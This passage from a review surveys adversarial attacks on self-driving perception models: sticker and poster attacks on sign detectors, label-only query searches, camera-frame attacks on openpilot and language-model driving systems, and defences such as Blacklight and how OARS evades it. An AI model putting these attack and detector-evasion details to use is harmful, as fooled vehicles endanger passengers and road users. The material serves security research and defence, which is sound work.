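A hiding attack can fail overall because it works poorly over one range of distances. FTE hid the sign from its known detector in 74.5% of frames between 25 and 30 metres, but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. This also explains how RP2 and FTE can have a higher SysHA on other detectors than on the known one. The other detectors were harder to fool at some distances, but on average they had no distance range where the attack almost always failed.

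The comparison reverses for appearing attacks. SIB's appearing version fooled fewer frames than its hiding version, yet its SysAA was 87.6% on the known detector and 64.2% on the six others. Refinements therefore matter less. When Wang and colleagues added the nested pattern to RP2's appearing attack, the average share of frames fooled rose by 22 percentage points, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

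These measures are better than frame averages, but they depend heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The tests showed that one second is long enough but included nothing shorter. At 30 mph, the formula gives SIB's hiding attack about 70% on its known detector if the car needs one second, but only about 0.1% if it needs a twentieth of a second. The 45.1% in the table is an average over guessed values of t.

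Multiplying the probabilities for each stretch also assumes that the stretches are independent. A sticker that fools the model at 20 metres probably also fools it at 18 metres, in the same light and from nearly the same angle. The formula therefore tends to make hiding attacks look too weak and appearing attacks too strong. If all ten chances in the ten-chance example always had the same result, the hiding sticker would succeed 90% of the time and the fake sign 10%.

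Speed also affects how to read the 6.67%. With t at one second, a car covering the last 30 metres has about 13 chances to store the sign at 5 mph and about two at 30 mph. A sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance would succeed on about 24% of passes at 5 mph and 79% at 30 mph. So the roof tests may have made hiding attacks unusually difficult, and some of the failed stickers might do better at normal speeds. Motion blur and the shorter time in view could change this in either direction.

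Storage can't be the whole explanation, though. None of the six stickers worked on the one car that didn't store signs, and the only car that any of them fooled did store stop signs. The scoring may have favored the car without storage, since an attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign before passing it. Even so, these results suggest that the cars' detectors themselves were harder to fool than the research models, at least with these stickers.

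### Posters that cars read as signs

If storing signs helps appearing attacks, they should do better on production cars, and the test by Ma and colleagues fits this. Two of them, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, also worked on the four-car study. Ma and colleagues' attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make a poster that a detector identifies as a sign but most people don't. They adjust the generator's input until YOLO v5 detects the sign, and steer the image away from features that people rely on, such as the word "STOP", which one poster replaces with a ghost.

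The researchers drove two production cars from leading brands past 60 cm posters that imitated a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign. The posters stood either straight ahead or to one side, and the researchers made ten passes for each arrangement while someone in the back seat watched the display. After each pass, they moved the car away and made sure it had cleared the stored sign. The cars displayed the fake sign on 97% of passes.

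DiffSign may transfer well because it doesn't depend much on quirks of one model. In the digital test where SIB did badly, DiffSign's fake stop sign fooled YOLO v5 in 82.2% of cases and averaged 82.8% on the seven other detectors. Without the word "STOP", it still fooled the model in 82% of pictures, while only 19% of people's answers identified a stop sign. Removing the sign's shape or colour reduced the attack's success on the model more. Detectors apparently rely less on the lettering than people do, and if production models do too, an attacker can exploit this without knowing anything else about them. Ma and colleagues say that the reasons for the transfer remain poorly understood.

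The 97% and 6.67% results are consistent because a car that stores detected signs is easier to fool with a fake sign and harder to fool by hiding a real one. A poster also gives the attacker more freedom, since it doesn't have to keep a real sign visible underneath. However, the test covered only two cars and two kinds of sign, on a sunny afternoon. Ma and colleagues also calculate that the stop-sign poster would succeed every time at night against a car that stores detections. They inferred this from results on a research model, which the poster fooled in only 47.8% of night-time frames, and didn't test it on a car.

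Other recent studies use real vehicles or real car cameras, but not the manufacturer's own model. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) tests printed patches against traffic-light detection on an automated Audi Q5 at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. The car ran the researchers' own software, built around the YOLO detector, and they had trained the patches on pictures of lights at the same site. The driving test was realistic, but the researchers knew the system they were attacking, so it doesn't show that the patches would transfer to a closed one.

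*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) used video recorded through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 while a parked car flashed emergency lights. One open-source detector's confidence that it saw a car fell from 0.98 with the lights off to 0.03 in a frame with them on. This is evidence about what reaches the camera, but the researchers had no access to Tesla's detector and say it may behave differently. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fall outside its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, so outside researchers have one less way to get such a result confirmed.

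### Could queries repair a failed transfer?

An attacker could combine transfer and queries by designing a sticker on a surrogate model and then using labels from the car to improve it. Park and colleagues' surrogate-guided search showed that this combination saves queries on ordinary image classifiers. Brunner and colleagues also used a surrogate's gradients to choose which changes to try. In both studies, the attacker could send any picture to the target and get an immediate answer.

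Zimmer and colleagues combine the methods in the other order. Their attacker queries one classifier for its confidence scores, perhaps through a car's debug interface, and wants the resulting infrared pattern to work on other systems too. They also suggest that the attacker could be the car's own user, watching the dashboard to see how the car classifies an altered sign. None of these studies took a sticker that had failed on a production car and used that car's labels to improve it.

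An attacker would need the fewest labels from a car by using them only to choose among finished stickers. Wang and colleagues needed a little over two hours per car to test 14 signs with three runs each, or about three minutes per run. If every new sticker had an independent 6.67% chance of working, an attacker would need 34 stickers for a 90% chance of at least one success, which would take under two hours to try once each. But the chances clearly aren't independent, because two of six stickers worked on one stop-sign function and none of 24 worked on the other four functions. An attacker with a car like the vulnerable one would probably succeed within an afternoon, while an attacker with one of the others might try stickers for weeks and find none that work.

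Improving a failed sticker step by step would be much harder. A label-only search that starts from a failure has to wait until some change makes the car miss the sign, and a car that stores signs hides nearly all progress before then. If the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign on each approach, a sticker that works half the time at each chance succeeds on only 0.1% of passes, because it must work all ten times. Raising the rate at each chance to 70% increases success to only 2.8% of passes, so the attacker would almost always see the same correct stop sign on the dashboard before and after the change.

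The attacker could instead start with something that does hide the sign, such as a board covering all of it, and shrink it towards a small sticker. GRAPHITE does roughly this on a computer, using tens of thousands of queries. Using a surrogate model to choose which parts to remove first might greatly reduce that number, but it would have to fall to a few hundred before the search was practical on a road.

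The attack is easier for someone who has the car's computer on a bench. If the surrogate left 250 candidate stickers to compare, each in 100 simulated views, testing them would take 25,000 queries, or about 42 minutes at ten images a second. The attacker could also read the result for each frame before the car stores anything, and so measure whether a change had helped.

Appearing attacks are also easier to improve using only what the dashboard shows. A poster that has a 5% chance of producing a fake sign at each of ten opportunities per pass will produce one on about 40% of passes, and raising the 5% to 10% lifts that to 65%. An attacker could detect a difference of that size from the car's labels with roughly 50 passes per poster, or about five hours to compare two posters.

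## Does a misread image make the car drive dangerously?

It can, but one wrong label in one frame is rarely enough. The error usually has to last for a while and affect something the car is about to act on, and every later check has to miss it. Most of the evidence comes from simulators and recorded video. In some of the most alarming experiments, the attacker knew the whole system or could change the camera images inside the car.

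Researchers test this in two ways. In an open-loop test, they feed recorded images to a model and compare its output with the correct output. In a closed-loop test, the model's output controls a real or simulated car, which changes what the camera records next. Only a closed-loop test can show whether the car recovers from an error or goes on to drive dangerously.

### From a missed sign to a missed stop

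Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h, and a sticker on the sign makes the detector miss it. At 20 frames a second, the car moves 0.7 metres between frames. If the detector misses the sign in one frame and finds it in the next, the tracker fills in the missed detection and the car stops as usual.

A sticker that hides a stop sign for longer can be dangerous even if it stops working before the car reaches the line. A car making an ordinary firm stop, at 3 m/s², has to start braking 32 metres before the line. If it first detects the sign at 15 metres, it must brake at 6.4 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. At 10 metres it must brake at 9.6 m/s², about the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road. Delaying detection by 1.6 seconds can therefore do as much harm as hiding the sign completely, unless the car had already stored the sign from further away.

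If the camera misreads a stop sign, a detailed map could still make the car stop, because it can list permanent stop signs. It does not help with temporary signs, signs put up since the last update or the colour of a traffic light. The car could also use the map to reject a fake speed limit, but if it always followed the map over the camera, it would ignore real signs at roadworks.

Radar and lidar measure where things are, so they can detect a vehicle that the camera has missed. They help much less with misread signs, such as speed limits, because they may detect a sign but normally can't read what is printed on it.

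The planner can also limit the damage. A car that misreads a 30 km/h sign as 80 shouldn't accelerate into a vehicle it has detected ahead, or take a sharp bend at 80. Production systems typically cap acceleration, and some also limit the steering angle. But these limits only catch extreme commands, so they wouldn't stop a car from driving past a missed stop sign at a steady 50 km/h.

With driver assistance, the human driver is the last check, but may react too late if the car swerves suddenly, as the Tesla did when it followed stickers into the oncoming lane. Drivers have a better chance if the car misses a stop sign, because they can see the sign themselves and start braking well before the line. A robotaxi has no driver to correct it, but even if it misses a stop sign, whether anyone gets hurt depends on who else is at the crossroads.

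### Errors that build up over several frames

An attacker can get past the tracker by making the error look like ordinary movement. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* does this with a fixed pattern on a vehicle. As the victim's car approaches, its camera records the pattern from a changing angle, and the detector misplaces the vehicle by more in each frame. In the main tests, the average error was 0.12 metres in the first frame, 0.29 in the second and 0.52 in the third.

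That drift resembles a vehicle starting to cut in. The software's prediction of the vehicle's path was then wrong by about 3 metres on average. The researchers tested two sets of tracking, prediction and planning software, which braked hard in 55.3% and 62.2% of cases.

How steadily the error grows seems to matter more than how large it gets. In a test on one detector, the researchers stopped requiring the error to grow evenly from frame to frame. The final error shrank by only a quarter, from 0.68 to 0.51 metres, but the rate of hard braking fell from 57.5% to 26.7% with one set of software and from 65.0% to 41.7% with the other.

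These figures need some caution. The attacker had full access to the detector, and a pattern designed on one detector shifted the vehicle's detected position by at most 0.13 metres on another. The researchers added the patterns by computer to 220 recorded scenes, chosen because the vehicle was close to the car's path and the viewing angle changed enough. The paper's highest success rate, 87.5%, means seven of eight scenes, and the researchers had optimised the pattern on those same eight. They also counted braking as hard once it reached 3 m/s², which is no more than in the ordinary stop in the example above. Braking at that rate for no reason is dangerous mainly when another vehicle is following closely.

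### Driver assistance: the openpilot experiments

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead by estimating that vehicle's distance and relative speed. A wrong label may not change either estimate. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* makes this point about earlier attacks, which mostly changed an object's class or the probability of detecting it. To cause a crash, an attacker has to make the vehicle ahead seem further away or faster than it is.

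Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how large the distance error can get. They altered the image of the vehicle ahead in recorded driving videos, then ran the model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, on the altered videos. The table shows the average error in metres. A positive error means the vehicle appears further away than it is.

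| Attack | Attacker's access | Vehicle within 20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | None | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| FGSM (one step along the gradient) | Full | 18.34 | 4.25 | 3.92 | 4.65 |
| Auto-PGD (many steps along the gradient) | Full | 34.45 | 8.43 | 8.11 | 8.49 |
| CAP-Attack (updated for each frame as the car moves) | Full | 29.62 | 6.73 | 6.42 | 6.83 |

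With Auto-PGD's average error, a vehicle 15 metres ahead would appear almost 50 metres ahead. Random noise had almost no effect, so an attacker who knows nothing about the model can't expect to cause such errors by luck. However, the test was open-loop, so no car sped up because of these errors. The study also gives no distance results for query-based attacks.

The same study also tested the attacks on stop-sign detection with YOLOv8, a public object detector, and they ranked very differently. The detector still found 89% of the signs under Auto-PGD, the attack that had distorted distance estimates most, compared with 63% under random noise and 61% under FGSM. An attack's strength on one task therefore seems to be a poor guide to its strength on another.

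*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks*, which introduced CAP-Attack, provides the closed-loop evidence. The researchers connected openpilot to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and added emergency braking, collision warnings and a simulated driver. The attacker knew the whole system and used a malicious software update to alter live camera frames, trying to make the car accelerate into the vehicle ahead.

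The attack succeeded every time in four high-risk scenarios without the safeguards, and in 82.6% of cases with them. The safeguards worked much better against a simpler attack based on Auto-PGD. That attack never succeeded with them and succeeded in roughly half of cases without them, judging by the paper's statement that the new attack did 1.9 times as well.

Timing explains part of the difference, because making a car accelerate does no harm on an empty road. The researchers worked out when acceleration would be most dangerous and attacked only then, which caused 28.6 times as many hazards as attacking at random moments. An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign can't choose what the traffic is doing when a car arrives.

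The result also shows why tests without safeguards can be misleading. The paper compares nine earlier attacks on driving systems, and none of those tests included both a complete emergency braking system and a human driver. The 82.6% figure may not apply to a car whose emergency brake has its own radar, because the standard openpilot simulation has no radar. An emergency brake that relies on the same camera as the cruise control can fail along with it.

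### Crashes in a simulator, with time to spare

*Multi-Scenario Simulation of Machine Learning Based Vision Attacks in CARLA* (Huang, Ellis and Belguith, 2025) compares an attacker with full access to the model and one who sees only its scores. The first used FGSM, and the second used SimBA, which makes small changes one at a time and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in the right answer.

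Both attacks caused collisions in over 60% of urban runs and over 95% of motorway runs, compared with 12% and 3% without an attack. Keeping the model's internals secret therefore offered little protection when the attacker could see its scores. The result doesn't apply to an attacker who sees only labels, because SimBA needs the scores.

Neither attack would have been fast enough on a real road. Huang and colleagues assume that a car has less than 50 milliseconds to process each frame, and even the most efficient attack would have to run at least 60 times faster to meet that limit. It must therefore have taken about three seconds per frame, and a car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres in that time. The crashes show what could happen if an attacker could calculate the changes almost instantly.

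An attacker who uses a sticker doesn't face this deadline, because they design the sticker in advance. But the same sticker has to work in frame after frame, while an attacker with access to the car's computer can alter each frame differently.

### Do more sensors help?

Cars differ in how much they rely on cameras. According to *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks*, Tesla's Autopilot and Subaru's EyeSight use cameras alone for adaptive cruise control, while openpilot and Baidu's Apollo combine cameras with radar. Robotaxis typically also carry lidar.

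Extra sensors help only if the software uses them to correct the camera. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the CARLA simulator by disturbing only the cameras of two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser. Transfuser, for example, combines camera images with lidar. The attacker had no access to either model and made no queries.

In their most damaging attack, sound waves disturb the camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. The researchers simulated this by blurring the images directly. The table gives the driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each offence. A collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7.

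| Camera frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| Every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Transfuser's score of 36 is consistent with two collisions with other vehicles (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36), although the attack affected fewer than two frames a second. So the intact lidar didn't keep the car safe. A single network that combines data from all the sensors may never check one sensor against another, as a separate lidar-based emergency brake could.

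Interfuser has a separate safety controller, which Sahu and colleagues credit for its smaller losses. But Interfuser drove so cautiously that, even without an attack, it stopped often and ran out of time after 74% of the route.

The study used only one 1,130-metre route, and some results are erratic. Under several versions of another attack, which simulated electromagnetic interference, Interfuser scored 100, well above its score with no attack. The blur is also easy to see and isn't tailored to any model, so the blur results are better evidence of how the cars handle bad images than of how they handle adversarial examples.

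*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton et al., 2022) also studies systems that combine camera and lidar. But the attacker in that study interferes with the lidar, so the results can't show how such a system would respond to an altered sign.

### When the output is a path

An image classifier's label either changes or stays the same. Many driving models instead output a path as a list of coordinates. These shift slightly with every new image, so an attacker who wants a yes-or-no answer has to decide how large a shift counts as a change.

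Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, do this for trajectory prediction, the step in which a car estimates where other vehicles will go next. Their attacker drives near the victim along a slightly unusual path, so that the victim's software predicts a turn or a change of speed that isn't coming. To measure success, they calculate

d = (1/L) · Σ (pᵢ − sᵢ) · uᵢ

where pᵢ is the predicted position at step i, sᵢ is the vehicle's actual position at that step, uᵢ is a direction such as left, and L is the number of steps. The answer is "yes" if d exceeds a threshold, which they set at 2 metres sideways or 3 metres forwards or backwards.

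The search then works like the Boundary Attack, but it alters paths instead of pictures. This is a much smaller problem because the model's input on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, was only four past positions of the vehicle, or eight numbers. With 1,000 queries per scene, the attack succeeded in 76% to 81% of cases on models without a map. Adding map data to one of these models cut the rate from 78% to 41%, probably because the map makes some false turns implausible.

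The attack is label-only in a limited sense. The search uses only a "yes" or "no", but someone has to calculate that answer from the full predicted path and the vehicle's actual later positions. The researchers had both because they ran the models on recorded scenes. An attacker on the road wouldn't see the victim's predictions, and would also have to drive the altered path very accurately. Li and colleagues say a falsely predicted left turn could trigger emergency braking, but these experiments didn't include a planner or a moving car.

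Success rates for attacks on end-to-end models also depend on how success is defined. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the model's planned path would hit something, leave the road or stray too far from the lane. On recorded simulator images, the attack succeeded in 87.1% of daytime cases and 86.0% of night-time cases against SimLingo, a driving model built on a language model. It needed gradients from part of the network, so it is far from label-only. Each altered image took about 6.7 seconds to make.

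Zeng and colleagues dismiss query attacks as too slow for real-time driving, which is a fair objection only if the attacker searches while the car is moving. An attacker could instead use a copy of the car's computer to design a sticker beforehand.

An attack can also succeed without making the car drive badly. In *Beyond Crash*, the attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car and shows patterns that steer the victim towards a different destination. If a rear camera shows that the victim isn't turning sharply enough, the attacker's system switches to a stronger pattern. In the CARLA simulator, this worked for 34 of 39 pairs of intended and false routes. The researchers also tested it on a small model car.

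The attacker prepares all the patterns in advance, using the car's model weights or a surrogate model. The car is meant to keep obeying traffic rules, so it would stay within limits on speed and steering. The danger is to passengers, who may end up somewhere the attacker has chosen.

### When the output is a sentence

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text. If the prompt asks what the car should do next, the output might be "slow down" for one image and "reduce speed" for another. An attacker who counted every change of wording as a success would include many changes that make no difference to the driving.

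The results in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* show how misleading text scores can be. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed altered images on surrogate models, without querying the target models, and then tested the images on the targets. The overall score of DriveLM, a model that answers questions about driving scenes, fell from 53.6 to 46.3, but accuracy, one of the five measures in that score, stayed at exactly 70%. Much of the fall came from measures of how well the answers matched the reference text.

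They also tested LMDrive, a language-based model that controls the car, in a closed loop in CARLA. Altering the camera images once every 50 frames cut its driving score from 49.3 to 40.0. The effect is real but modest, and the model completed only 59% of its route even without an attack.

The researchers tested what the paper calls real-world attacks on "AD vehicles" using two small robots on a track they had built. They put printed patches on a model stop sign and on another robot that served as an obstacle. The robots completed 13 of 18 runs without the patches and 2 of 18 with them. This shows that printed patches can disrupt a physical machine controlled by such a model. It is weak evidence about road cars, because the robots failed 5 of the 18 runs without any attack, and the researchers had designed the patches using photographs of the same track.

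### Would anyone recognise an attack after a crash?

After a crash on a public road, investigators might struggle to tell an attack from a fault. Detectors also miss signs and vehicles without any tampering, and the car's records might show only that it failed to detect something. The attack in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* was designed to look like noise, human error or an accident.

A sticker might still be at the scene after a crash, but a projected image would be gone. To link either to the crash, investigators would ideally have the camera frames and the exact software version the car was running. They could then test whether the car's mistake disappears when they remove the alteration from the images. The manufacturer holds much of this data, as the researchers who broke into Tesla's computer pointed out. Any public count of crashes attributed to adversarial examples is therefore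 probably too low, and a count of zero wouldn't show that nobody had tried an attack.

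## What can manufacturers do against label-only attacks?

An attacker who has only labels must get them from the model, find a change that the model misclassifies, and rely on no other part of the car catching the error. Manufacturers can interfere at each step. Defences at the first step don't stop transfer attacks, because these never query the car.

### Keeping labels away from outsiders

With secure boot, the computer checks its software's digital signature before running it, so an intruder can't easily load a program that feeds stored images to the sign detector and records the outputs. Locking the debug ports, which engineers use to read a chip's memory, blocks another way in. Both protections raise the skill an attacker needs, but neither is foolproof, as the Berlin students showed when they took over Tesla's computer by disturbing its power supply.

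Encrypting the model's weights helps less. If attackers can still feed their own images to the model, encryption only forces them to work from labels instead of gradients, and a label-only search on a test bench takes only hours.

Protecting the input would probably help more. For example, the camera could sign each frame so that the computer rejects images from any other source. An attacker would then have to show each candidate image to the camera on a screen. This is slower and noisier than replacing stored images, but still much faster than driving past a sign.

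Making dashboard displays less informative would probably do more harm than good. An attacker gets at most one filtered label per approach from the dashboard, so there is little left to hide. But a driver who sees "85" appear on a 35 mph road can tell that the camera has misread something.

### Detecting the search itself

An online service can look for the attack in its incoming queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this defence, which relies on label-only attacks submitting long runs of nearly identical pictures. The service stores past queries, compares each new one with them, and rejects the query or bans the account if the match is too close.

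*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) made comparing queries fast enough for a large service. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the picture into overlapping segments and turns each segment into a short code. Near-identical pictures share many codes. Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries and the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 on average. When the service rejected every query that Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded, even if the attacker switched accounts.

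That result held for about three years. Then *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), by a team that included several of GRAPHITE's inventors, pointed out that rejections give the attacker information. Its method, OARS, uses early rejections to learn how different two queries have to be to avoid rejection, then draws new candidates until the service accepts one. The best OARS attacks succeeded almost every time against each of four detection systems, including Blacklight.

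Detectors that look for similar queries face an additional problem in cars, because a car's camera constantly produces near-identical pictures. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) mixed attack queries with ordinary photographs and stills from video cameras. With Blacklight's standard settings, 49% of the queries it flagged in the Boundary Attack test on ImageNet were harmless, as were 37% in the HopSkipJump test. Most of the false alarms came from the camera stills. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) also warns that harmless queries can be similar enough to set off this kind of detector.

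Lee and colleagues add a second check on how the model's confidence changes over a series of similar pictures. During an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the confidence values form a pattern that a statistical test can detect. This check cut the share of flagged queries that were not part of an attack to 9% for the Boundary Attack and 4% for HopSkipJump, and the defense still caught at least 98% of the attack queries.

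The second check probably would not work as well while driving. As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows in the picture and the detector's confidence normally rises, so innocent footage from a car also shows a pattern over time. Lee and colleagues' example of innocent footage is a CCTV feed, which need not show this rise.

The bigger obstacle is that attackers can own the computer that runs the model, whereas Li and colleagues assume that the defender hosts the model and sees every query. An attacker with a car computer on a bench can disconnect it from the network, wipe its memory between queries or run the detector without the monitoring software, and has no account that could be banned. A rate limit doesn't help either, because any limit that lets the car drive also lets a search on a bench finish within hours. A moving car also can't refuse to classify a camera frame because it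 resembles the previous one.

Query detection still makes sense for a supplier that offers its perception model as a cloud service. It may also catch attempts to clone the model, since *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes this approach as a defence against model stealing.

A manufacturer could apply a looser version to reports from its fleet. A car that passes the same spot hundreds of times while its sign readings keep changing would stand out, provided the attacker left the car connected. Fleet reports could also reveal a finished sticker if many cars suddenly stopped detecting a sign they had detected the week before.

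### Making the model harder to fool

Some defences, such as the defensive distillation described earlier, only hide the model's gradient. Suppose a model gives 100% confidence in "stop" for every picture up to the decision boundary and 0% beyond it. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the boundary has not moved, so a binary search can still find it. Withholding confidence scores fails for the same reason.

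Adding random noise to the input is a better obstacle, because it makes labels near the decision boundary unreliable. An attacker can repeat each query and take the majority answer. This takes longer, but the delay matters little when the attacker has the system on a test bench. Noise also does little against a sticker that already works from many angles and in changing light.

The more direct approach is to move the boundary away from ordinary pictures, or to clean each picture before the model sees it. Chen and colleagues, whose attacks on openpilot's distance estimates are described above, also compared defences. They tried three kinds of image processing:

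- median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood
- random resizing, padding and noise
- reducing the number of brightness levels

They also tried adversarial training on a mixture of attacks, and using a diffusion model (an image generator) to rebuild a clean version of the picture. The table shows some of the results. The distance errors are averages under Auto-PGD, the strongest attack on distance. A negative error means that the vehicle ahead seems closer than it is. FGSM is a simple gradient attack, and RP2 is the sticker attack.

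| Defence | Distance error, within 20 m | Distance error, 60–80 m | Stop signs found, FGSM | Stop signs found, RP2 | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | 61.0% | 83.8% | None |
| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | 75.0% | 83.6% | About 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | 70.5% | 81.3% | About 20 ms |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | 63.4% | 83.8% | About 20 ms |
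| Adversarial training, mixed attacks | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | 95.2% | 89.0% | None |
| Diffusion model | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 94.0% | 90.0% | 1–2 seconds |

Image processing did not help against the stickers, which fits the earlier evidence that coarse patches survive blurring. The diffusion model worked well but is far too slow, since a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres while the model cleans one image. Adversarial training is therefore the most practical of the five defences.

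How well adversarial training works depends heavily on which attacks it includes. A sign detector adversarially trained only on RP2 stickers found 54.5% of signs in images with random noise, fewer than the 63.1% that the original detector found without adversarial training.

This study shows less clearly how the defences affect normal driving. Chen and colleagues report how well defended detectors perform on clean images only for a sixth method, contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent altered versions of a picture in similar ways. Those detectors found 97% to 98% of signs in clean images but only 52% to 59% under FGSM, no better than without a defence.

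For the other methods, the test closest to normal driving uses random noise, which hardly affects the undefended distance model. At 60 to 80 metres, random resizing changed the average error from 0.14 metres to −24.18 metres. A car that underestimates the distance to traffic by 24 metres may brake for no reason.

The model with mixed adversarial training did even worse in that one test, with an error of −43.04 metres. Chen and colleagues treat this as a trade-off for robustness at close range. It could also be a fluke, because the same model's errors at that distance stayed below 1.5 metres under all three deliberate attacks.

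All of these gains are probably overstated. The tests appear to reuse pictures made against the original models, whereas an attacker who owns the defended car would search for new ones that fool it. None of the attacks was label-only, so the RayS result described earlier is better evidence that adversarial training also helps against label-only attacks.

### Patch defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change of a specified kind can alter the label. PatchGuard, an early certified defence against patches, uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small region of the picture. A single patch can therefore affect only a few features, and it can change the label only by making their values abnormally high. PatchGuard finds those values and masks them.

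Feng and colleagues used GRAPHITE to attack PatchGuard, with access only to labels, on 50 pairs of small CIFAR-10 pictures. The attack took an average of 153,400 queries and changed about 16% of the pixels. The altered pictures fooled the model in 72.5% of simulated views. In one case, changing ten of the 1,024 pixels made the model label a dog as a cat. The simulated views varied less than those for road signs, with rotation of at most 10 degrees and no changes in lighting.

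This is consistent with PatchGuard's guarantee, which applied only to a single patch, because GRAPHITE scattered its changes across the picture and so affected many features at once. Later certified defences are more flexible. PatchCleanser, for example, covers different parts of the picture in turn and compares the resulting labels, which works with almost any classifier. But its guarantee also depends on assumptions about the patch, such as its maximum size, and an attacker using stickers doesn't have to meet them.

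### Checking the camera against other evidence

A car can also compare the camera's output with earlier frames, other sensors or a map. Sahu and colleagues built a detector that compares three overlapping camera views and two successive frames. In simulation, it correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as normal or as one of three attacks, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card.

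The perfect score is little evidence that the detector would catch new attacks, because it was trained on examples of the same three attacks it was tested on. A method trained only on normal images spotted the blurred frames but missed every frame with added ghost objects. Sahu and colleagues also assumed the attacker didn't know about the detector, and they didn't test whether an alarm would have prevented any of the crashes.

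A sticker on a sign might still pass this kind of check. It is a real object, so overlapping cameras capture the same thing, and it stays in place from frame to frame. Attackers can also design attacks to be consistent over time, as in the camouflage experiment above.

Requiring several detections before the car stores a sign makes fake signs less likely to work but makes real signs easier to hide. In the earlier example of ten independent chances to detect a sign, requiring three detections instead of one means the fake sign succeeds on 7% of approaches instead of 65%, but the hiding sticker succeeds on 93% instead of 35%.

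A map could ease the trade-off. The car could accept a single detection where the map already lists a stop sign and require three where it doesn't. Adding a map roughly halved the success of the trajectory attack described earlier. Signs missing from the map, such as new and temporary ones, would still be easier to hide.

### Getting past several defences at once

An attack that evades one defence may fail against another. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) scored query attacks on their ability to survive JPEG compression, evade an automatic detector and escape human notice. They also designed ECLIPSE, an attack meant to balance all three. It smooths its changes to the image so that neighbouring pixels change together, and uses a surrogate model to decide where to make them.

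The attacks were meant to make a classifier label pictures of cats as dogs. A picture "survived" if compression lowered the model's confidence in "dog" by less than 0.05. A detector score of 0.5 means the detector did no better than chance, and 1.0 means it separated altered from normal pictures perfectly. The last column comes from a survey of 127 people.

| Attack | Survived compression | Detector score | Rated unaltered or only slightly altered |
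|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |

ECLIPSE has the best balance, but compression still weakened more than four in five of its pictures. The paper's conclusion gives a success rate of 89% under compression, which is misleading because it counts every picture for which the model's confidence fell by less than 0.3. The search stops once confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so even a drop smaller than 0.3 could mean a picture no longer counts as a dog.

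ECLIPSE isn't label-only, because it uses the confidence score. It needed a median of 8,125 queries and was tested only on digital pictures. The most useful finding for carmakers is that the pictures needed smoothing to survive compression, since only 0.7% survived without it. Carmakers therefore can't count on compression to stop coarse stickers.

### Using the attacks as a test

A carmaker often buys its camera module from a supplier that won't reveal the model inside. A label-only attack lets the carmaker, or an independent assessor, measure the module's robustness anyway. Feng and colleagues mention security testing as a possible use of GRAPHITE.

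The supplier would have to provide a way to feed in images and read the labels. The tester then chooses pairs of signs, such as a stop sign and a 30 km/h limit, and runs the same search on each pair with a fixed number of queries. The result for each pair is the smallest sticker found and the share of simulated views in which it works. At ten images a second, 100 pairs at 126,000 queries each would take about 15 days on one module. The tester can repeat the test after a software update or use it to compare two suppliers. Hiding a model's gradients does not improve its results, because the search uses only the labels.

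A successful attack proves that the module has a weakness, but not that a printed version would work on the road. A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness, because the search gives only an upper limit on the smallest change that would work, and a better algorithm may find a smaller one. Blacklight, for example, looked unbeatable until OARS defeated it. A module can also look several times more robust than it is if the tester doesn't know the preprocessing, so the supplier should disclose those steps even if it keeps the model secret.

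Even many failed attacks don't rule out a successful one. If 300 stickers chosen at random all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such stickers work. But an attacker doesn't choose stickers at random and needs only one that works.

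## How would the automotive cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 rate a label-only attack?

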